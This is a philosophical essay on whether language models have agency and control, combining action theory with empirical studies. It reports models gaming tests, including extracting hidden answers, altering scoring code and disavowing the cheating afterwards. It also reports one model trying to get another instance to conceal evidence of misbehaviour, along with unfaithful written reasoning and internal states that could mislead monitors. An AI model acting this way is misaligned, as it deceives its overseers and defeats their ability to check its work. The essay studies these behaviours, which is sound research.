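At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The meeting is on", it might give Monday 0.5, Tuesday 0.3 and Friday 0.2 (invented figures). The program then usually draws a word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variety only looks like choice. His wider argument has four premises:

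1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the features in premise 2.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first part of premise 2 depends on John Searle's distinction between what Keshet calls intrinsic and derived meaning. If someone looks at the yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought has intrinsic meaning. It is about a dog for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C has derived meaning. It is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake.

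The second part of premise 2 concerns ownership. Someone who promises to help a friend move house understands that she has committed herself. She can later admit that she broke the promise, or decide that she should never have made it. Keshet thinks a language model has no point of view from which to do either. It might generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later a justification for breaking one, but it could not reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

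To support premise 4, Keshet argues that a model trained on text learns only how words relate to one another, and that adding images and sounds has so far connected its words to the world only weakly. He also denies that models deliberate when they write out intermediate steps or compare several answers. In his view, they produce those steps as they produce any other text, and usually select an answer because it is likely or frequent, without recognising any reason for it.

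Keshet is right that drawing a word at random is not making a choice. But developers can turn off the randomness so that the model always outputs the most probable word, and he would hardly say that the model then chooses. The important question is whether the process that computes the probabilities before the draw takes account of reasons.

His description of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, which is true when a model is learning to predict human text. But developers commonly go on to train models by reinforcement on the models' own answers. Sekatskaya adds that critics who call language models mere text predictors confuse what developers trained a model to do with how it does it. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal picture of the world, a model may have one.

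Keshet says his argument is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's approach, and that models also fail their standard because statistical correlations govern models' behavior. But Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a mechanism would respond if the reasons were different. A statistical process may or may not do so, so calling a model statistical doesn't show that it fails their standard.

Much of the argument therefore depends on intrinsic meaning, and Keshet takes no position on what makes meaning intrinsic. If it requires conscious experience, the dispute is about consciousness. If a state means something to a system because the system uses it to navigate and correct itself, the states of some machines might have intrinsic meaning. His conclusion also allows for a middle position in which an AI system is an agent without being morally responsible, as apes can be.

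### Nothing at stake

A second argument against AI agency comes from the enactivist tradition, which bases agency on the way living things sustain themselves. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Xabier Barandiaran and Almendros, who work in this tradition, conclude that current language models are not agents at all. They apply Barandiaran's earlier conditions for a minimal agent, which must have its own boundary, its own norms and control over its exchanges with its surroundings.

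Bacteria meet these conditions, and sugar is good for them because they would die without food. A language model doesn't make or repair anything that keeps it running. Its developers set the standard for a good answer, and a bad answer doesn't damage the model. The model also responds only after someone else starts the exchange. A language-model agent comes closer to meeting only the last condition.

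If this is right, making models more intelligent won't make them agents. A crude robot that had to find its own power and replace its own parts would come closer to being an agent than a model that can explain quantum mechanics. This is a reasonable account of what organisms have in common, but it is less clear why control should depend on self-maintenance. Suppose an engineer built a machine that had every capacity of a human adult but needed people to maintain it. The machine could carry out plans, review its motives and respond to reasons. Dung finds it implausible that such a machine would not be an agent, and holds that a theory should not rule out artificial agents before anyone has examined them.

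### Beliefs, desires and reasons in machines

The strongest positive case starts with belief and desire, the states on which Davidson based his theory of action. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the residents of Smallville, language-model agents in a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. A program records each agent's observations in a file, then uses a language model to select the important ones, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day, which the model can revise.

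The file for one resident included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited people around town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into her plans. On one common view of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident seems to meet this condition. On another view, an agent wants whatever we must suppose it wants to make sense of its behaviour, and her many conversations would have little in common unless we suppose she wanted the party to happen. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that most theories give similar results. The exceptions are theories that tie states like desire to conscious experience, such as the view that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen.

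Keshet would presumably object that a sentence in a file has only derived meaning, just as a shopping list is about milk only for the person who reads it. But a shopping list has no effect unless someone reads it, whereas in Smallville the system that stores the sentence also acts on it. Keshet leaves open whether that makes the sentence meaningful *for* the system.

Patrick Butlin argues that some machines act for reasons. He has in mind systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Some of these systems also learn a model of their environment. Suppose a robot values reaching its charger at 10 points and has learned that the route through the kitchen works with a probability of 0.9 and the route through the hall with a probability of 0.6. The kitchen route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and the hall route 6. If the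 robot finds out that the kitchen door is usually shut, so that the probability drops to 0.1, the kitchen route falls to 1 point and the robot switches to the hall at once. A robot that had learned only the scores 9 and 6 would keep trying the kitchen until enough failures had lowered that route's score below 6.

According to Dung, Butlin concludes that a robot of the first kind acts for reasons, because it represents facts that favour its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. Dung thinks this shows only that the robot compares outcomes. The parts of a person's brain that control movement may also compare outcomes when she reaches for a cup, without her having any reason for the exact path her hand takes. Dung suggests that an agent's reasons must involve its own beliefs, and that the agent may also need to be able to reflect on them and accept or reject them.

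If it were necessary, most animals would never act for reasons. By Hurley's less demanding standard, the robot might have one small island of practical rationality, limited to getting to its charger.

Sekatskaya makes the stronger claim that current language models already respond to reasons to some extent. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel can't be both perfectly honest and perfectly encouraging, so she has to compromise. A model in the same position can't follow a fixed rule. Sekatskaya argues that it has to keep track of what the user wants, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

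She requires only weak responsiveness, a standard Fischer and Ravizza gave up because the killer on the ferry met it. To show that a model has guidance control, she would need to show that it recognises reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and that the mechanism producing its behaviour is its own. A possible answer to her question is that an interpreter can convey a client's reasons perfectly without sharing them. The interpreter has her own reasons for doing the job, such as her fee, but it isn't obvious that a model has any reasons of its own.

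### Could a language model be more than a wanton?

If a line in a file can count as a desire, another line might count as a second-order volition. Suppose someone adds to the party planner's file that she wants her wish to be honest, rather than her wish to please, to determine what she says. For this line to be a volition, she would have to favour honesty when the two wishes conflicted, notice afterwards if she had flattered someone, and take steps to avoid doing it again. Frankfurt required little more than this, since he allowed that someone might form a second-order volition capriciously.

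It seems absurd that adding one sentence to a file could turn a wanton into a person, but that may count against Frankfurt's account as much as against the machine being a person. Watson's objection that second-order desires are just more desires applies here too, because the new line in the file has no special authority over the others.

As with apes, it is hard to tell whether a language model cares which desire moves it. Unlike an ape, the model can say that it does, but it has learned from countless descriptions of people struggling with their motives, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not anything in it corresponded to the struggle. Its statements about its motives are therefore good evidence only if they also predict what it does.

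Frankfurt's later accounts are easier for a machine to satisfy. If identification is the default condition, a model identifies with every motive it doesn't resist. If satisfaction is the absence of any tendency to change, developers could train a model to be satisfied with anything, although Frankfurt also required that satisfaction come from the agent's own evaluation of itself, and a model simply trained to be content would not meet that requirement. Bratman's account is harder to satisfy, because policies get their authority from organising a life over time, and a model that forgets each conversation has very little life to organise. Sekatskaya similarly thinks that a fully developed digital agent would need a stable personality and a memory that carried its beliefs and intentions forward.

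### Is training more like manipulation or upbringing?

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, published a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have and hopes Claude will endorse. If Claude says that it endorses them, that is weak evidence by itself, since training a model on such values could produce that answer however shallow the endorsement was. It would be stronger evidence if the model applied the values sensibly to problems its developers had not foreseen, and kept to them when they conflicted with its other motives.

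For Frankfurt, that would be enough, however Claude came to have the values. On a historical account, it also matters whether the developers did to Claude what the dean did to Beth.

A model's first training clearly differs in one respect from what the dean did to Beth. The dean replaced values she already had, whereas a model has none before that training begins. The model is more like Ernie, whom Diana created for a purpose of her own, or like a young child. But a child gradually makes up his own mind about what his parents teach him, and it is not obvious that a model takes part in its training in this way.

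An AI system may take part in its own training to some extent. Sekatskaya describes a method that Anthropic pioneered in 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles and developers then train it on the results. The model uses some judgement to decide whether an answer fits a principle, but the method gives it no opportunity to reject the principle. This is closer to Plum's rigorous training in Pereboom's third case than to an ordinary childhood.

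If developers retrain a model to replace its already settled values, the comparison with Beth is much closer. Sekatskaya counts any such change as manipulation if the system has the capacities of an agent and doesn't consent. She also argues that a model able to respond to reasons will treat a constitution as an external constraint and pretend to accept it for fear of further retraining.

This argument works better for retraining than for first training. A rule is an external constraint only for someone who already wants something else. If the first training forms what the model wants, there may be no earlier self for the rules to constrain. Sekatskaya could reply that a model picks up other goals along the way, before its developers have finished. That is possible, but experiments would have to show whether it happens. She also allows that an AI system could identify wholeheartedly with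 values it shares with people, so she objects mainly to enforcing the values, not to the values themselves.

McKenna distinguishes being responsible for an action from being responsible for what one has become. Even if training is manipulation, it need not make a model worse at carrying out plans or responding to reasons, but the model would lack control over its own character. Sekatskaya thinks a free digital agent would have to be able to change itself in line with its own values, and current developers have obvious reasons not to allow that.

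### Which thing would be the agent?

The comparison with Beth assumes we know what "Claude" or "the model" refers to, and there are at least three candidates. One is the model itself, the large set of numbers that training produces. Another is an instance, which is the model running in a single conversation, and thousands may run at once. The third is the character, the personality that appears in many conversations, although a model can also play quite different ones if asked.

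List argues that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware as the agent but doesn't settle which of the other candidates is. In Smallville, the agent can hardly be the model, because the residents all run on the same model but have different goals, and only one of them is planning a party. The best candidate is the individual resident, made up of a character, a file of memories, and the program that connects them to the model.

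An ordinary chatbot may have no such file. In this case, Sekatskaya follows Beckmann and Butlin in identifying the subject with what they call the virtual instance. During a conversation, the model's internal processing carries information from each word to the next, including anything that works as a belief or an intention. Nothing comparable connects separate conversations unless the developers have added a memory.

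Whether we treat the model or each instance as the agent affects several of the earlier arguments. Keshet's model praises promises in one conversation and excuses breaking them in another. If the model is the agent, it has contradicted itself, whereas if each instance is an agent, two instances have disagreed, as two people might. The choice also matters for training. If the model is the agent, retraining it may be like brainwashing Beth. But no instance persists through retraining. Each begins with its dispositions already in place, like one of Mele's minutelings, and retraining only determines what later instances will be like. Those who think a minuteling could be responsible for a decision have no obvious reason to excuse an instance because of its origin.

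Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that such questions have a single correct answer. They start from four conditions, based largely on Barandiaran's earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that for each condition, we can't tell whether a system meets it without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call these four choices a reference frame.

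Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates the first condition, because we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The second condition, that a system is the source of its actions, depends on which variables we include in a causal model. The third condition, that a system has a goal, requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because we could say that a thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The fourth condition, that a system is adaptive, depends on what counts as adapting. A program that always responds to the same situation in the same way is adaptive if it only has to act differently when the situation changes, but not if it has to change the rule it follows.

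Enactivists would object to the first step because they think an agent draws its own boundary, as a bacterium does by maintaining its membrane. They hold that an observer can fail to identify that boundary but doesn't decide where it is. This is a good objection for bacteria, but a language model doesn't draw any such boundary. Abel and colleagues may therefore be right about systems like language models, which enactivists refuse to call agents.

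Abel and colleagues also call the choice of a frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They mention that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behavior, but they have not worked out a rule for doing so. This approach is close to List's method, although he would say that the best explanation identifies a real agent. As with Shepherd's sets of circumstances, the choice need not be arbitrary once someone has a definite question. Suppose a language-model agent deletes a customer's files. If the customer wants to know whether another deletion is likely, she should ask about the model, since the next instance will share its dispositions. If she wants to know whether the agent understood her instruction not to delete anything, she should ask about the instance that received it.

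## What do experiments show about control in language models?

Both of the customer's questions about her deleted files depend on how the system behaves when circumstances change. Many experiments bear on this, but researchers designed most of them to test how capable or safe language models are, so it takes some care to say which form of control, if any, a result is evidence for.

### Eleven hours or 270

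The best-known measure of how well language-model agents carry out tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit research group. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives an agent over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then estimates the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete half the time. Length here means the time a person would need for the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

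In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol added code to its draft submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

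| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain why the middle interval is so wide. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

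Shepherd's definition of control helps to explain why the figures differ so much, though neither Shepherd nor METR connects time horizons with the philosophy of action. For Shepherd, control with respect to a goal is a success rate. Suppose that an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. If its goal is to solve the tasks within the rules, its success rate is 0.4. If its goal is to get the tests to accept its work, the rate is 0.7. Leaving out the three cheated attempts gives 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57, but changes the set of circumstances over which success is measured. The agent did the same things in all three calculations, so we can't say how much control it had without knowing its goal.

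Counting cheating as failure because METR sets the goal is right for a customer who wants working software, but it can hide a good deal of control. A pupil who is hopeless at mathematics may still be very skilled at stealing the answers to an exam. On Shepherd's account, the goal has to be part of the pupil's own plan, which the examiner's wishes don't determine.

To find out which goal an agent has, experimenters would need cases where the two goals lead to different behavior. They could repair the bug that made cheating possible and see whether the agent then solves the task. They could also tell it that no tests will follow and see whether it works just as hard. The answer may vary from task to task, since METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, there may be no single goal behind all the attempts, and any overall success rate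 would be misleading.

### Does a model do its best?

An agent can also fail because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare its performance with what it would achieve by acting at random, and with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

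goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly inaccurate, so it should measure each block several times. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. If it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task, its towers would average 17 cm. With these invented figures, its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it measures as carefully as it can.

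Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even when they had five or fewer blocks to arrange. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

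The scores depended on more than ability. In a harder task, models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the program randomly changed about a fifth of their moves and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness because they built as well here as when building was their only task. Two versions of GPT-4 built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the harder task. When the experimenters told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better, though still far from its best.

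This fills a gap in Shepherd's measure, which can't distinguish an agent that can't do better from one that doesn't try if both succeed equally often. But Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips a measurement might therefore be pursuing one of these other goals well.

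*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, their success is weaker evidence that they have the goals we want, because a system with other goals may also find it useful to behave well.

In one trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without taking any. It apparently recognised a reason but did not act on it, which raises the question of how well models respond to reasons.

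### Cheating and disowning it afterwards

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar pattern in more serious tasks. Models got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in a task or its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Some altered the tests or the scoring code, and others got hold of an existing answer that METR used to check their work. The models showed awareness that they were departing from users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked about it, so METR concluded that the cause was not a failure to understand what users wanted.

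In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity. The model recognises a reason not to cheat but cheats anyway, like the man who steals a book knowing it is wrong.

But the later answer and the earlier act may come from separate processes. When someone asks a model whether users want it to cheat, the question directs the model to what users want, and its training text contains many passages condemning cheating. It could give the right answer even if no such consideration played a part when it wrote the code. Similarly, a company's ethics officer may sincerely condemn what the sales department did, even though nobody in sales consulted her. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity in the mechanism that produced the action, so a disavowal from a different mechanism would not show that receptivity. And if someone asks in a new conversation, a different instance of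 the model answers.

To choose between these readings, we need evidence from the time of the act. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an attempt is hard to explain unless the process behind it registers that someone would object. But the process could register this without recognising a reason to stop, as the fanatic does when he puts off his attack until the police have left the station. METR doesn't link these incidents to the cheating it saw in its own tests, so they are at best indirect evidence about that cheating.

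Experimenters could test reactivity more directly by leaving a flaw in the scoring and changing only the reasons not to exploit it. They might tell the model that cheating will waste a colleague's afternoon, or that a hospital will rely on its code. If the model cheated less as the reasons became stronger, in a pattern that made sense, it would be reacting to them. If it stopped only when the instructions contained a particular phrase, it would be more like the man on the ferry who would put down his saber only if he saw a certain pipe.

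### Does the written reasoning show what moved the model?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the answer. If it were faithful, we could read it to find out whether a reason not to cheat played any part.

In some early tests, models' answers evidently did not depend on the written reasoning that was supposed to lead to them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models used their written reasoning to justify answers they had based on superficial cues in the prompt. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the right answer.

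Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model's written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions, without artificially planted hints. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

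Written reasoning seems to reveal more about how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. METR (2025) found that when a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. Similarly, a person can leave a hunch out of her explanation, but if she can do long division only on paper, she has to write down the figures.

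More recent work suggests that no single number can describe how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning. It also describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell from the text what the model is doing. A model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit something the overseer needs to know.

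A model that gives unfaithful reasoning may still respond to reasons. Huckleberry Finn gave a poor account of why he protected Jim, but many readers think he responded to a good reason. Unfaithfulness does undermine the text as evidence of which reasons the model responded to. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that these tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

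### Can a model notice its own internal states?

Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a model and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

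Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. To pass, it had to identify the injected concept correctly and report an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so injection doesn't just make the model agree.

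Most trials failed, however. In one, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. He warns that the model may have made up much of what it said about how an injected thought felt.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have since reproduced the basic result in models that anyone can download. It also describes an experiment in which Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training. The best result was a detection rate of 95.5 per cent with no false alarms, and correct identification of 71.2 per cent of concepts absent from the training. So the 20 per cent figure is not a fixed limit. But training a model to report one kind of interference doesn't show that it can monitor itself in general. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that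 this ability depends heavily on context, and one study found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning was.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether an action is the agent's own. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the reply, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it invented an explanation. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

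So when the model denies intending a word, it seems to use a record of what it was about to say. This isn't identification in Frankfurt's sense, because someone can intend an action without endorsing the motive for it. The unwilling addict, for example, could truthfully say that he meant to buy the drug. The experiment also shows that an outsider can make a model accept a word as its own by changing its earlier state, much as the dean changed Beth, though on a far smaller scale.

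### Can a model control its internal states?

Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and the concept of aquariums became more active in the models than usual. When he told them not to think about aquariums, the concept was less active than when he told them to, but often still above its normal level. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as an instruction. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the last stage of processing, so it had little effect on what the model wrote.

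Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a method called neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, saw up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each had a label, 0 or 1, that depended on the model's own internal activity in response to that sentence. The experimenters then set three tasks:

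- *Reporting.* The model predicts the label for a new sentence.
- *Explicit control.* The model writes a sentence that produces the internal activity for a given label.
- *Implicit control.* The experimenters supply the sentence, and the model has to shift its activity towards a given label while processing it.

The models had some success at all three tasks, but implicit control was much weaker than explicit control. In explicit control, the model writes its own sentence, so it can choose words that produce the right activity, much as someone might cheer herself up by putting on a favourite song. The models did best when the label tracked a meaningful distinction, such as between moral and immoral behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity.

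Lindsey doubts that even the implicit task isolates control. The examples make the model more likely to produce similar text, so its activity may change only because it is preparing to write such text. He admits that his aquarium experiment has a similar weakness, although he told the models not to write anything except the sentence.

Even if both experiments show real control, they don't show second-order volitions, for two reasons. First, the models change their activity because someone instructs them to or promises a reward. A wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, could also follow an instruction to think about aquariums. Second, a thought about aquariums need not incline anyone to do anything, whereas Frankfurt's addict wants a *desire* to stop moving him to act.

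A better experiment would give a model two conflicting tendencies, such as honesty and flattery. Researchers could secretly strengthen the tendency to flatter, as Lindsey strengthened concepts, and see whether the model noticed the tendency and worked against it without being told to. This would at least concern the model's motives. But a model that resisted flattery might only want to give an honest answer, just as the chimpanzees who played with toys might only have wanted more sweets.

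### Are a model's preferences stable?

Control in any of these senses is hard to attribute to a system whose goals change whenever someone rephrases a question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have fairly settled preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as the model's receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these events, and presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

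If a model prefers event A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and we can't rank the three events. Making each choice by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of them.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single ranking could predict a model's choices. They gave each event an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and used the formula

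probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the average values differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time.

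Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They asked five models survey questions and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They compared the same countries but added an option for no preference, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison. When they removed the option, unequal preferences reappeared.

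These results are compatible. An employer who thinks two candidates are equally good may still tend to pick the one with the familiar name if she has to choose. Her choices would fit a ranking that she doesn't accept and that, on Watson's 1975 account, would not be part of her values. The same could be true of GPT-4o, but its neutral answers might also be what its developers trained it to say. To find out whether the ranking or the neutral answers matter more, one would have to see what the model does when it must distribute something and can do so equally.

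Newer studies support both sides. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven recent models on choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and behaviour. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. This counts against the preferences being motives. By contrast, the cocaine users in Hart's experiment changed what they did when he offered cash instead of a voucher.

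*AI Revealed Preferences* studies choices between real tasks rather than between descriptions of events, and again finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The pattern therefore does not depend entirely on hypothetical questions.

Rewording a problem can still have a large effect on what models choose. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which an individual's interests conflicted with the group's. The models chose the second option 4.3 per cent of the time with one wording and 68.8 per cent of the time with a logically equivalent one.

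*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests something close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an intelligible pattern. It varies the content of statements step by step and checks whether a model's preferences move consistently in one direction. Eric, who would refuse to pay 1,000 dollars for a Super Bowl seat but see no reason against paying 1,001, would fail such a test. The paper finds that models are substantially less coherent than earlier work suggests. A model can therefore have almost no cycles in its preferences without showing that it grasps why one option is better than another.

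Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. This opposition need not reflect second-order desires, or any other attitude towards the preferences themselves. If a model prefers peace to war, it has reason to oppose a future in which it prefers war, simply because that future might contain more war.

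### When a good record is not enough

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes it harder to generalise from tests to ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may act from a different mechanism than it would on a customer's computer. Similarly, someone who turns down cocaine in a quiet research unit may take it at home.

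If the next model never cheats in METR's tests, the results alone won't show why. Its developers may have removed the tendency to cheat, the model may still have the tendency but respond to the reasons against cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only where nobody will notice. Similarly, a recording of Frankfurt's coasting car could look the same whether the driver was alert or asleep. METR says that it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

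Telling these models apart requires knowing what they would do in circumstances the tests leave out. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish this, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. Monitoring a model's internal activity might help, but Ji-An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 70B could sometimes use what it wrote to push the activity that distinguished moral from immoral sentences beyond its usual range. A monitor that relied on that activity might therefore give wrong results. They recommend focusing monitors on the activity a model is least able to control.
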